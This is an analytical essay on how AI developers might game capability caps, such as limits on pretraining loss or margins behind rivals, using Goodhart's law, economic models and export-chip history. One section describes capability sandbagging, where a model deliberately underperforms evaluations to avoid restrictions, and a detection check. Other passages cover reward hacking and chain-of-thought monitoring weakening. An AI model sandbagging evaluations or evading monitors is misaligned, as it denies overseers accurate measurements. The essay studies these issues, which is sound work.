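Manheim and Garrabrant modeled a regulator that accepts whatever scores *above* a threshold. A ceiling instead accepts whatever scores below one, which reverses the regressional effect. AI models that pass are on average somewhat stronger than their scores indicate, because some scored below the ceiling only through bad luck on the test. This happens even if every developer is honest.

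The extremal effect looks weaker under a cap, since the cap keeps scores within a range that researchers have already observed. But the effect can return if a developer pushes something the cap doesn't limit to an extreme. For example, a developer barred from lowering its pretraining loss any further might run far more reinforcement learning than anyone has before, and past experience would then be a poor guide to how strong a model with that loss can be.

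Under a ceiling, the causal and adversarial effects matter most, and they usually occur together. The developer designs the model, trains it and often runs the tests, so it has many ways to change the score without changing the model's ability. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of this a cobra effect, in which an incentive leads someone to exploit a cause of the score that the rule-maker overlooked. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

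*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose that one token in 500 contains a Z, and that a developer trains its model to treat those tokens as almost impossible, which adds 50 to the loss on each. The average loss rises by 50/500, or 0.1. A model that would have had a loss of 0.68 now has 0.78 and satisfies a rule that loss must stay above 0.70, even though it has lost only the use of one letter. An auditor who broke the loss down by token would spot something this crude. But Kaplan makes a more general objection, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). He argues that changes to the training method could worsen the loss figure at almost no cost without weakening the model.

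### Scoring low is easier than scoring high

Under a restraint commitment, a developer benefits when its model scores *below* its true ability. Most complaints about benchmark gaming are about scores that are too high. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), for example, is concerned with contamination, in which test questions get into the training data, and with tests designed to make a product look good. It warns that a regulator may approve a system because of a good score when the system's real capabilities are quite different.

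Campbell described test scores in American schools being gamed both upward and downward. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions on the final test. Elsewhere, staff were rumoured to have run the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. Police forces made a crackdown on crime look successful by not recording some crimes and recording others as less serious ones.

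Gaming a benchmark downward is much easier than gaming it upward. A student who knows no chemistry can't get 90% on a chemistry exam without cheating, but a good student can deliberately get 60%. If nobody leaked the questions, a high score shows that a model is at least that able. But a restraint commitment needs an upper limit on ability, and a low score doesn't establish one. Keeping the questions secret, the usual defence against gaming, doesn't help either, because it stops a model from memorising answers but not from deliberately giving wrong ones.

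Low scores were useful to developers even before anyone proposed limits on loss. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing models partly by pointing to upper bounds on the risk. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities help them make that case.

A model may also underperform of its own accord. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) defines "capability sandbagging" as a model deliberately doing worse on an evaluation to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring. The model then deceives its developer too, so a developer that publishes the low score may be honest. A developer that tells its model to fail is gaming the commitment, and earlier research cited in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) showed that frontier models can follow instructions to underperform selectively.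 Outsiders would see the same low score in both cases.

*Below-Chance Blindness* borrows a check from forensic neuropsychology. Someone who does significantly worse than random guessing must know the right answers in order to avoid them. When researchers told small models to underperform, the models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the check did not work well on them. It would also be of little use against a developer under a cap, who might need to lower a score from 91% to 89%, still far above the 25% that guessing would produce on a four-choice test.

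Reward hacking is a different problem. Training pushes a reward signal up, and the model finds ways to collect the reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a related case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Developers want to fix faults like this because they make models worse, whereas a developer that games a ceiling has a model that works as intended and a score that understates its capability.

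### Five tests and one lucky run

The easiest way under a ceiling requires no special training and no instructions to the model. Suppose that a model's true ability is 100, the cap is 99, and luck moves each test result up or down with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that one test comes in at or below the cap is

$$P(\text{score} \le 99) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{99-100}{2}\right) = \Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.31$$

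where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that at least one of five independent tests does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^5 \approx 0.84$$

The developer runs the test five times and reports a run that passed, although the model is still over the cap. The score is genuine, and anyone who repeats the test has nearly a one-in-three chance of getting a passing result too. The developer has not lied unless it says or implies that it ran the test only once.

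A standard deviation of 2 is plausible. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 was 6.4 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of just under 2, although some of that uncertainty concerns the benchmarks themselves and would not vary from run to run. Other tests are noisier. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein called METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy".

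Retesting is unlikely to hide a large lead, though. If the model's true ability were 102, it would have only a 29% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and at 104 only a 3% chance. Each additional attempt also helps less than the one before. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* analyses the upward version, keeping the highest-scoring of *n* samples, and shows that the amount of optimisation grows only logarithmically with *n*. For the model at 100, the lowest of five runs would average 97.7 and the lowest of a hundred about 95.

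These figures depend on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that Goodhart's law is very weak in that case but can become strong if extreme errors are more common. For a ceiling, the danger is a test that occasionally scores a model far too low. Fable 5 is an innocent example. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, it scored 93% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but only 56% if refusals by its safeguards counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. A developer that could choose how to count refusals could get a very strong model under a cap.

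Ordinary noise is easier to deal with. If the rule used the average of all five runs, the model at 100 would pass 13% of the time instead of 84%, and with 25 runs it would pass less than 1% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise describes the regressional variant as seemingly the easiest to beat. But averaging works only if the adjudicator knows how many runs there were, so either the developer must register them in advance or someone else must conduct them.

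### Why a developer might satisfy the metric and miss its purpose

Retesting is one tactic. The general argument that developers will find some tactic or other has four premises:

1. The developer gains from capability whether or not the metric tracks it.
2. The developer can develop or display tracked and untracked capability separately.
3. Breaking the commitment is costly.
4. Outsiders see mainly the metric.

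Therefore the developer will satisfy the metric and not its purpose.

The conclusion is a prediction about incentives, and a comparison of costs shows when to expect it. Let *V* be what the developer would lose by really holding back, *P* the penalty for a breach, including the damage to its reputation, *g* the cost of gaming the metric, and *q* the chance that outsiders detect the gaming and treat it as a breach. A developer that cares only about these costs will game the commitment if

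$$g + qP < V \quad\text{and}\quad g + qP < P$$

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that *V* is 100, *P* is 150, *g* is 10 and *q* is 0.2. The developer's loss from gaming is then 10 + 0.2 × 150 = 40, compared with 100 from restraint and 150 from an open breach. Each premise keeps one of these four values high or low, and a large enough change in any one value would change which option has the smallest loss.

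**If untracked capability were worth little**, *V* would fall, and at 30 the developer would hold back. This could happen to a company whose customers choose models by their index scores, since it would lose sales by scoring low and gain little from abilities the index missed. But a developer that uses an internal model to speed up its own research benefits from whatever the model can do, even if no customer knows about it. People who want restraint worry most about this use.

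Gaming would be expensive if tracked and untracked capability always rose together, and with *g* at 80, restraint again becomes the cheapest option. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why Epoch AI can summarise a model's results in one number. But this correlation is the kind of regularity Goodhart had in mind, and it comes from a period when developers had little reason to break it. There is already evidence that capability can separate from pretraining loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that the ECI of freely downloadable reasoning models rises about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as it does at their frontier overall. Economists make a similar point with a model of a worker who has two tasks and is paid for only one. Even if a developer couldn't build the two kinds of capability separately, it might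 still be able to make a strong model do badly on the test.

Nobody would game a promise that they could break openly with little penalty. With *P* at 10, an open breach costs less than gaming, which would cost 12. A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. Some banks made a similar choice near the end of the corset. By February 1980, 22 of them had placed £104 million in penalty deposits, and the total reached £456 million by July. The Bank of England suggests that some accepted the heavier penalties to protect their market share once they knew the scheme was about to end. So a developer that games a commitment presumably thinks it has some force. Raising the penalty doesn't necessarily produce restraint, because no penalty will deter a developer that is certain to escape detection.

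Better information for outsiders raises *q*. At 0.7, gaming costs 115 and the developer does better to hold back. Evaluators inside the company could raise *q* because they could see an internal model's work as well as its score. Detection alone is not enough, though. Everyone in the London markets knew about the bank bills, and analysts routinely published money-supply figures that included them, but the bills kept growing because they didn't count towards the ceiling. *q* was close to zero even though detection was almost certain. Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may hold back from acting when they notice manipulation. A government or industry body that had negotiated a limit on AI models could be tempted to do the same.

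A developer that sincerely wants restraint differs from all of these cases because its *V* may be zero or negative. It would stop when its models became too capable, even if the metric allowed it to continue. It could use a published cap as a warning and as a way to coordinate with others. It could still overshoot by accident. An overly capable model might pass a test by chance, or researchers might improve untracked abilities because customers asked for them.

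An honest developer would also have trouble proving its sincerity, because a developer that games the metric can publish the same score. Disclosing information that helps competitors is weak evidence of sincerity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Yet a company might accept that disadvantage to get a metric that suited it. Letting outsiders choose the tests and run them on internal models would be stronger evidence, since a developer with hidden capability would risk exposing it. Refusal would prove less, because an honest developer may have trade secrets to protect.

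## Staying just below a rival's score

A relative cap ties one developer's limit to what its rivals release, so its effect depends on how they respond to each other. If *s* is a score, the rule is

$$s_{\text{own}} \le \max(s_{\text{rivals}}) - m$$

where *m* is the margin the developer has promised to leave. With a margin of zero it may draw level with the best rival, and a negative margin allows it a small lead.

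### One leader that has promised nothing

Suppose that Anthropic has signed and OpenAI hasn't. OpenAI then sets the pace, and Anthropic earns the most by releasing the strongest model the cap allows as soon as the cap allows it. The public frontier is rising by about 14 ECI points a year, so each point of margin delays Anthropic by about 26 days, and a two-point margin keeps it about seven weeks behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by seven months on average, a gap that would take a margin of about eight points to match.

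A developer can stay just below the cap without weakening a model, because developers often finish several sizes at once. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three sizes of GPT-5.6, which Epoch AI scored at 161.06, 158.86 and 156.21. Under a cap of 160, OpenAI would have had to hold back only the largest.

Without a margin, the delay can be trivial. Claude Fable 5, which took first place on 9 June, would have waited 86 days for a rival to pass it, but its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, would have waited only one. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 2 September (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*), and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the next day. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, gives Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, so Astra's launch would have cleared Fable 5.1 for release. It would not have done so under a promise tied to the Intelligence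 Index, because Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra five points below Fable 5.1.

OpenAI sets the pace throughout, so the case for such a promise rests on whether OpenAI would slow down with nobody close behind.

### Does a close follower push the leader?

In many economic models of research races, a leader works hardest while a rival is close enough to overtake it and eases off once its lead is safe. A follower that keeps its promise not to overtake removes that threat, but it can still take customers. If Anthropic sells a model that is almost as good for less, OpenAI has to cut its prices or widen its lead.

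OpenAI's chance of widening the gap depends on whether Anthropic already has a stronger model it hasn't released. Suppose OpenAI moves from 160 to 163. If Anthropic still has to build a matching model, OpenAI may keep the larger lead for months. If Anthropic already has one and held it back only because of its promise, it can release that model the next day, and OpenAI gains very little. Shops that promise to match any price similarly give competitors less reason to cut theirs, because any cut will be matched at once. So a follower with a strong internal model might weaken the leader's reason to advance. But the follower would have to build that model first, which wouldn't reassure people who worry about what developers do with unreleased models.

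The history of the index gives some support to both sides. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023 and that no later model has led for much more than three months. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI released nothing that scored higher than GPT-4 until April 2024, 40 days after Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since Opus took the top spot, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. Progress sped up around the same time, going from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, according to Epoch AI.

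This change could mean that close rivals made the leader progress faster, but developers had also found a better method, which would be expected to have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration, and all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training is easiest. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed none. If rivalry had simply made everyone work harder, that measure should probably have shown some acceleration too, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it.

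OpenAI released some models too soon after being overtaken for them to have involved new research, since nobody plans and trains a frontier model in three weeks. It released o3 just 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead, and Epoch AI dates o3's first publication to the previous December. GPT-5.2 Pro came 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. A rival's launch may lead a developer to release a finished or nearly finished model earlier, but the argument for staying behind depends on a much larger effect.

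OpenAI also kept advancing when no rival's released model was close. Between February and April 2026, it broke its own record twice, and its lead over the best of those models grew from 1.2 points to 5.8. It may have feared rivals' internal models, which the index could not include.

People who think a follower adds little also point out that the leader has other rivals. We can check their claim by leaving Anthropic out and measuring how much further behind OpenAI its nearest competitor would have been.

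| Date | OpenAI's best model | Best rival | Best rival without Anthropic | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.29 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 146.93 | Grok 4, 146.91 | 0.02 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.07 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.06 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.06 | 0 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.55 | Claude Opus 4.6, 154.98 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.61 | 0.37 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.71 | Claude Opus 4.7, 155.93 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.61 | 1.32 |
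| 1 September 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.71 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | Kimi K3, 157.33 | 5.15 |

Until the spring of 2026 the reply was about right, because if Anthropic had released nothing, some other company would have been almost as close behind OpenAI. By September it was wrong, at least on this index. Anthropic was then the only developer near OpenAI, and without it the nearest competitor would have been more than four months of progress further back. A promise to hold back therefore matters most when only two companies are in contention, which is also when the company making the promise gives up the most.

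### When everyone has promised

If every developer signs with a margin of zero, the highest published score stops rising. A positive margin has the absurd result that the leader can't release anything as good as the model it already sells. With a two-point margin and a leader at 160, the second developer must stop at 158, which limits the leader's next model to 156.

Under a universal freeze, the first developer to release a stronger model breaks its commitment and suffers the consequences. Its rivals may then release models up to the new score without breaking theirs. Each developer that wants the freeze to end would therefore want another developer to break it first.

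Game theorists call this a war of attrition, and a small example shows how long it might last. Let *c* be what each of two identical developers loses by waiting another month, and *P* the penalty for going first. Waiting is worthwhile only if the rival may crack in the meantime and save the developer the penalty. The two are balanced when the rival's chance of cracking in a given month is *c*/*P*. If *c* is 5 and *P* is 60, that chance is one in twelve for each developer, or about one in six for the pair, and the average freeze lasts

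$$\frac{P}{2c} = \frac{60}{2 \times 5} = 6 \text{ months}$$

Doubling the penalty doubles the wait. This calculation assumes that both developers want to leave the pause. A developer that values the pause for its own sake loses nothing by waiting, and two such developers could wait indefinitely.

A developer that never signed faces no penalty. On 1 September 2026, the best Chinese model on the index, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 5.15 points behind Fable 5. If US developers had frozen that day while Chinese developers didn't sign and advanced at the frontier's usual pace, the Chinese developers would have caught up in four or five months and lifted the cap for everyone. A freeze of that length might still be useful for safety research, but companies that hadn't signed would control when it ended.

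If the agreement covers only releases, companies could keep improving their models internally. At 14 points a year, a six-month freeze would build up seven points of unreleased progress, all of which would reach the public within days of the first breach. Developers would also have a reason to move staff and computing power towards abilities the index doesn't track, since they could sell those improvements during the freeze.

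### Taking turns in the lead

The phrase in the old understanding about Anthropic was "not *meaningfully* advance the frontier", which suggests that a small lead is acceptable. Let the permitted lead be *d* points. Two developers that both start at 160, with *d* = 2, could spend a year like this:

| Month | Developer | Score | Lead over rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | A | 162 | 2 |
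| April | B | 164 | 2 |
| June | A | 166 | 2 |
| August | B | 168 | 2 |
| October | A | 170 | 2 |
| December | B | 172 | 2 |

The frontier has risen 12 points without either developer breaking the rule. Each releases the best model it is allowed to, which raises the other's limit, so they don't have to conspire. In general, the frontier can rise by *d* times the number of alternating releases.

Epoch AI's estimates of the real trend depend on the period and the version of the data. Ivanov cites an estimate of 16.6 points a year. The scores of the two developers in the table would rise at 72% of that rate, while each developer truthfully told the public that it had never meaningfully advanced the frontier. With nine releases instead of six, their scores would rise faster than the trend.

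Even without gaming, frontier scores rise in small, frequent steps. From September 2024 to June 2026, developers set 12 new ECI records after the first model in Epoch AI's reasoning series, or about seven a year, with an average gain of 2.2 points. The Decoder also describes the jumps as faster but smaller than before.

A two-point rule could still have delayed releases. In seven of those 12 steps, OpenAI was beating its own record rather than taking turns with a rival. Nine or ten of the 13 record-setters were more than two points ahead of the best rival model when they came out, depending on whether two launches on the same day count against each other. GPT-5.2 Pro would have exceeded the limit by 0.01 points. GPT-5.5 Pro, which led by 5.8 points, would have waited 47 days for Fable 5 to come within two points.

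A small permitted lead therefore restrains a developer that has pulled ahead but does little to restrain two developers with similar scores. Anyone worried about racing would want the opposite. The drafters could fix this by limiting the developers' combined progress, for example by allowing the frontier to rise six points a year no matter who raises it. But that would be an absolute cap that rises on a schedule, and the developers would have to agree on who gets to use the six points.

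### When "just below" can't be decided

A rule with a margin of zero or two points needs a measurement precise enough to detect leads that small. The ECI mostly isn't, since the new leader's 90% interval overlapped with the previous leader's in 11 of the 12 record steps.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro show what this means for an adjudicator. Their intervals correspond to standard deviations of about 1.9 and 1.8 points. If the errors were independent, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of

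$$\sqrt{1.9^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.6$$

If the true gap were one point, the scores would then put the two models in the right order only about 65% of the time. To be 95% sure that a model is really below its rival, the adjudicator would need a measured gap of about 4.3 points, which is nearly four months of progress. Errors shared by the two models would reduce the required gap, but Epoch AI's published intervals don't show by how much.

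New data can also change which model leads after a release. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported Epoch AI's scores as 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the data behind Epoch AI's July analysis of GPT-4's long lead, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead, by 161.29 to 161.00. By September Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.77 points. If Anthropic had promised not to take the lead, it would have been in breach in June and September but not in July. Larger gaps can change too. Claude Opus 4.5 was three points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the September data, but one point behind in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a profile page from a later version of the index.

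The parties could agree to use whatever the index showed on the day of release and ignore later revisions. That would usefully settle who had complied, though not who was ahead. A developer acting in good faith could stay four or five points below the rival's score and accept the lost sales. A developer acting in bad faith would aim for the rival's exact score and blame any overshoot on noise, and an outsider couldn't tell from a single release whether that was true.

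Looking for a pattern across many releases might help, since it doesn't require proving intent in any one case. When people gain by staying under a threshold, economists expect *bunching*, with too many cases just below the threshold and too few just above it. But a developer releases only a handful of flagship models a year, and near misses happen by accident. In the September data, Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.09 points below the best rival score on the eve of its release, and Opus 5, released within six months of it, is 0.12 points below. Anthropic had made no promise tied to rivals' scores, but if it had, these two results would have looked like strong evidence of gaming.

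### The ratchet effect

A developer under a relative cap also has to consider how releasing a model now will affect its later limits. Economists studied a version of this problem in Soviet-style planning. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* gives the example of a factory that got a higher target in later years if it met its current one, so its manager had a reason not to do too well. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the manager's choice as a trade-off between a bonus now and harder targets later.

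A simple version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit above target. Each year the planners close a share *λ* of the gap between the target and actual output, and the manager discounts the future at a rate *r*. One extra unit brings in *b* this year but raises every later target a little. After subtracting those losses, the manager keeps

$$b \times \frac{r}{r + \lambda}$$

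If the planners close half the gap each year and the discount rate is 10%, the manager keeps only a sixth of the bonus (0.1/0.6). The planners may believe they are paying generously for effort while the manager sees almost no reason to make any. They could avoid this by fixing targets many years ahead, but they would have to ignore what they learned along the way. Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied the harder case, in which planners make only short-term contracts and revise the terms after seeing the first period's results.

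Under a relative cap, a strong release loosens the limits on other developers, so a leader still has an incentive to hold back. For example, a leader that hasn't signed the commitment might have a finished model that scores 166, while its rivals have all signed and are waiting at 160 with stronger models in reserve. If the leader releases the full model at once, the rivals soon match it, and the leader gets one brief period in front. If it releases versions at 162, 164 and then 166, it gets three. The published frontier would rise slowly and the leader would look restrained, although it had the strongest model all along and could use it for its own research.

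This tactic depends on the leader having no serious rival outside the agreement. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran a laboratory labour market in which workers could hide how productive they were to avoid tougher terms later. Many did so when there was no competition, but the effect almost vanished when the experimenters introduced competition, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. An AI company that held back a finished model while an unsigned rival was weeks behind would be making the mistake that most of those workers avoided. Members of an agreement therefore have more room to hide their capabilities when it covers more of their rivals.

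### Chips designed to a published limit

No developer has yet worked under a relative cap, so nobody can check how close to the cap one would aim. But Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has designed products around a published limit. US export rules of October 2022 required a licence to sell China a chip that combined high computing power with an interconnect of 600 gigabytes per second or more. The interconnect carries data between chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of them working together. Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly 600, so the company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which ran at 400 and had largely the same computing power.

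The chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the interconnect, the feature its customers would miss less. It did much the same with its next generation to make the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, and Epoch AI quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining. R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, came out in January 2025 and scored within three points of OpenAI's o1, the best model of the time. DeepSeek presumably had to put some engineering effort into working around the slower interconnect, but it still got close to the frontier.

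In October 2023 the US government dropped the interconnect threshold and used total computing power together with computing power per unit of chip area, which covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the new measure of computing power, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. This is a clear example of bunching, and Nvidia was acting within the rules.

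The comparison with AI models is imperfect. The export limit was absolute and legally binding. Nvidia knew the number before it designed the chip, and it could measure interconnect speed far more exactly than anyone can measure a model's general ability. Nvidia also broke no promise by designing around the rules, because it had never agreed to respect their purpose. A developer that had volunteered for restraint would have to justify doing the same.

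A moving limit is harder to design for than a fixed one, because a developer can't know a year ahead what its rival will score. The developer can get around this by preparing several sizes of a model and choosing among them at release. A voluntary promise would also be harder to change than an export rule. The US government rewrote its metrics within a year of the A800's release without needing Nvidia's consent, but the parties to a promise would all have to agree to new terms, including whichever party was benefiting from the old ones.

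## Gains that the metric does not record

Nvidia got under the 2022 export limit by slowing its chips' interconnect while leaving their computing power largely unchanged. A developer under a cap can do something similar by shifting research funding from what the metric measures to what it doesn't. This doesn't require disguising a model or timing a release. How much capability the developer recovers this way depends on how the two kinds of research affect each other.

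### Effort on two tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A school that pays teachers for test scores, for example, may get more drilling for the test and less of everything else. A cap discourages the measured work instead, but a simple version of their model covers that case too.

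Let *t* be the effort a developer puts into tracked capability and *u* the effort it puts into untracked capability. Each unit of either brings in 3, and the developer's payoff is

$$3t + 3u - \frac{t^2 + u^2}{2} - ctu$$

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the one before. If *c* is positive, the two kinds of work are substitutes, meaning that doing more of one raises the cost of the other, perhaps because they compete for the same chips and researchers. If *c* is negative, they are complements, and doing more of one lowers the cost of the other.

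For any *t*, the payoff is highest when *u* = 3 − *ct*. With no cap, the best choice is to set both *t* and *u* to 3/(1 + *c*). The table shows the effect of a cap that cuts *t* to half that value.

| | Substitutes (*c* = 0.5) | Complements (*c* = −0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best choice without a cap | *t* = 2, *u* = 2 | *t* = 6, *u* = 6 |
| Best choice under the cap | *t* = 1, *u* = 2.5 | *t* = 3, *u* = 4.5 |
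| Change in total effort | 4 to 3.5 | 12 to 7.5 |
| Change in payoff | 6 to 5.63 | 18 to 14.63 |

Effort moves from tracked work, *t*, to untracked work, *u*, only when the two are substitutes. Each unit cut from *t* then adds *c* units to *u*. Here *c* is one half, so total effort falls by only an eighth. If the two are complements, *u* falls along with *t*, and total effort falls by more than a third.

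The cap reduces the developer's payoff by about 6% with substitutes and 19% with complements. A developer that cares only about its payoff will therefore be more willing to sign in the substitutes case, where the cap restrains it less.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) use the same chips, so a limit on pretraining frees computing power for RL. But RL starts from a pretrained model and probably achieves more with a better one. Pachocki argues that later methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, the two would seem to be complements, and a limit on pretraining loss would slow almost everything, though his own company's figures don't fit that view very well.

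### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki made his proposal on 22 November 2026, in the post that published OpenAI's loss figures. One of his reasons for using loss is that ordinary benchmarks don't stay useful. Today's tests would be almost meaningless for GPT-2 or GPT-3, and by the time of GPT-4, models were close to full marks on tests from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post. Loss has no comparable maximum score.

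Pachocki also thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so a falling loss can be an early sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI has an internal evaluation in which models try to solve open mathematical problems. Once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to see one breakthrough after another. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

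OpenAI is close to that range. Its loss fell only from 0.913 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.888 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Eleven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses, with a break in February 2026. The fitted loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

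Pachocki stresses the danger to oversight. OpenAI looks for bad intentions partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI reported on 10 November that as loss falls, models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. A limit on loss would allow more time to develop another way to monitor them.

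Under the proposal, by the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68–0.70 range, frontier developers would have agreed on how to evaluate such models, how to look for holes in the safety arguments for them, and what to make public. They would also commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow.

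Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea and hoped that the field could agree on common limits, but most of the terms are still missing. 日本時事新聞 points out that Pachocki did not specify a value for the limit, a penalty for crossing it or anyone to check the measurements. Davidmanheim records that when critics raised problems with comparing companies, several people at OpenAI replied that the idea was not yet a specific proposal.

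Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki himself names. One is that companies are hard to compare when they use different data and split text into tokens differently. Another is that loss doesn't correspond to any practical test, so nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can, say, break into a bank.

He also points out that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. It can't be zero, because some text is unpredictable however good the model is. If the minimum for OpenAI's test data is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 38% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same fall would remove only about 13%. A limit at 0.70 might therefore be far stricter, or far looser, than its drafters intended.

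The remaining weakness is that loss does not capture advances outside pretraining. As 杨 (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning do not change perplexity but can greatly improve a model's performance. OpenAI's own models are the best example.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures, released Anthropic's, and set both companies' losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on his post. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, so its losses can't be compared with Anthropic's.

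| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on AECI, but their losses differ by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 and scored 12 points lower. If developers had agreed in May 2024 never to go below a loss of 0.90 on OpenAI's test data, OpenAI could still have built o1 and o3. The rule would have blocked GPT-4.5, which is weaker than o3, but no model stronger than o3 until GPT-5 in August 2025, which had a loss of 0.893.

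Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points across three versions between June 2024 and February 2025, while its loss stayed the same to three decimal places. More recently, Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 while the loss fell by only 0.002, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points while the loss fell by 0.011. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, but its score of 175.8 was 3.6 points lower.

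*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Some of the gain presumably came from letting the model think longer before answering, which uses more computing power per question. The pretrained model's loss doesn't record either source of improvement, and a developer under a cap could increase thinking time without training anything.

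These numbers warrant caution because Anthropic computes AECI itself, largely from benchmarks outsiders don't have. It also tested its own models with the best internal settings but OpenAI's in their public form. That doesn't affect comparisons among OpenAI's models much, and Epoch AI's public index ranks them in a similar order, with o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06. The gap between those two is 4.4 points on Epoch's index and 6.5 on AECI.

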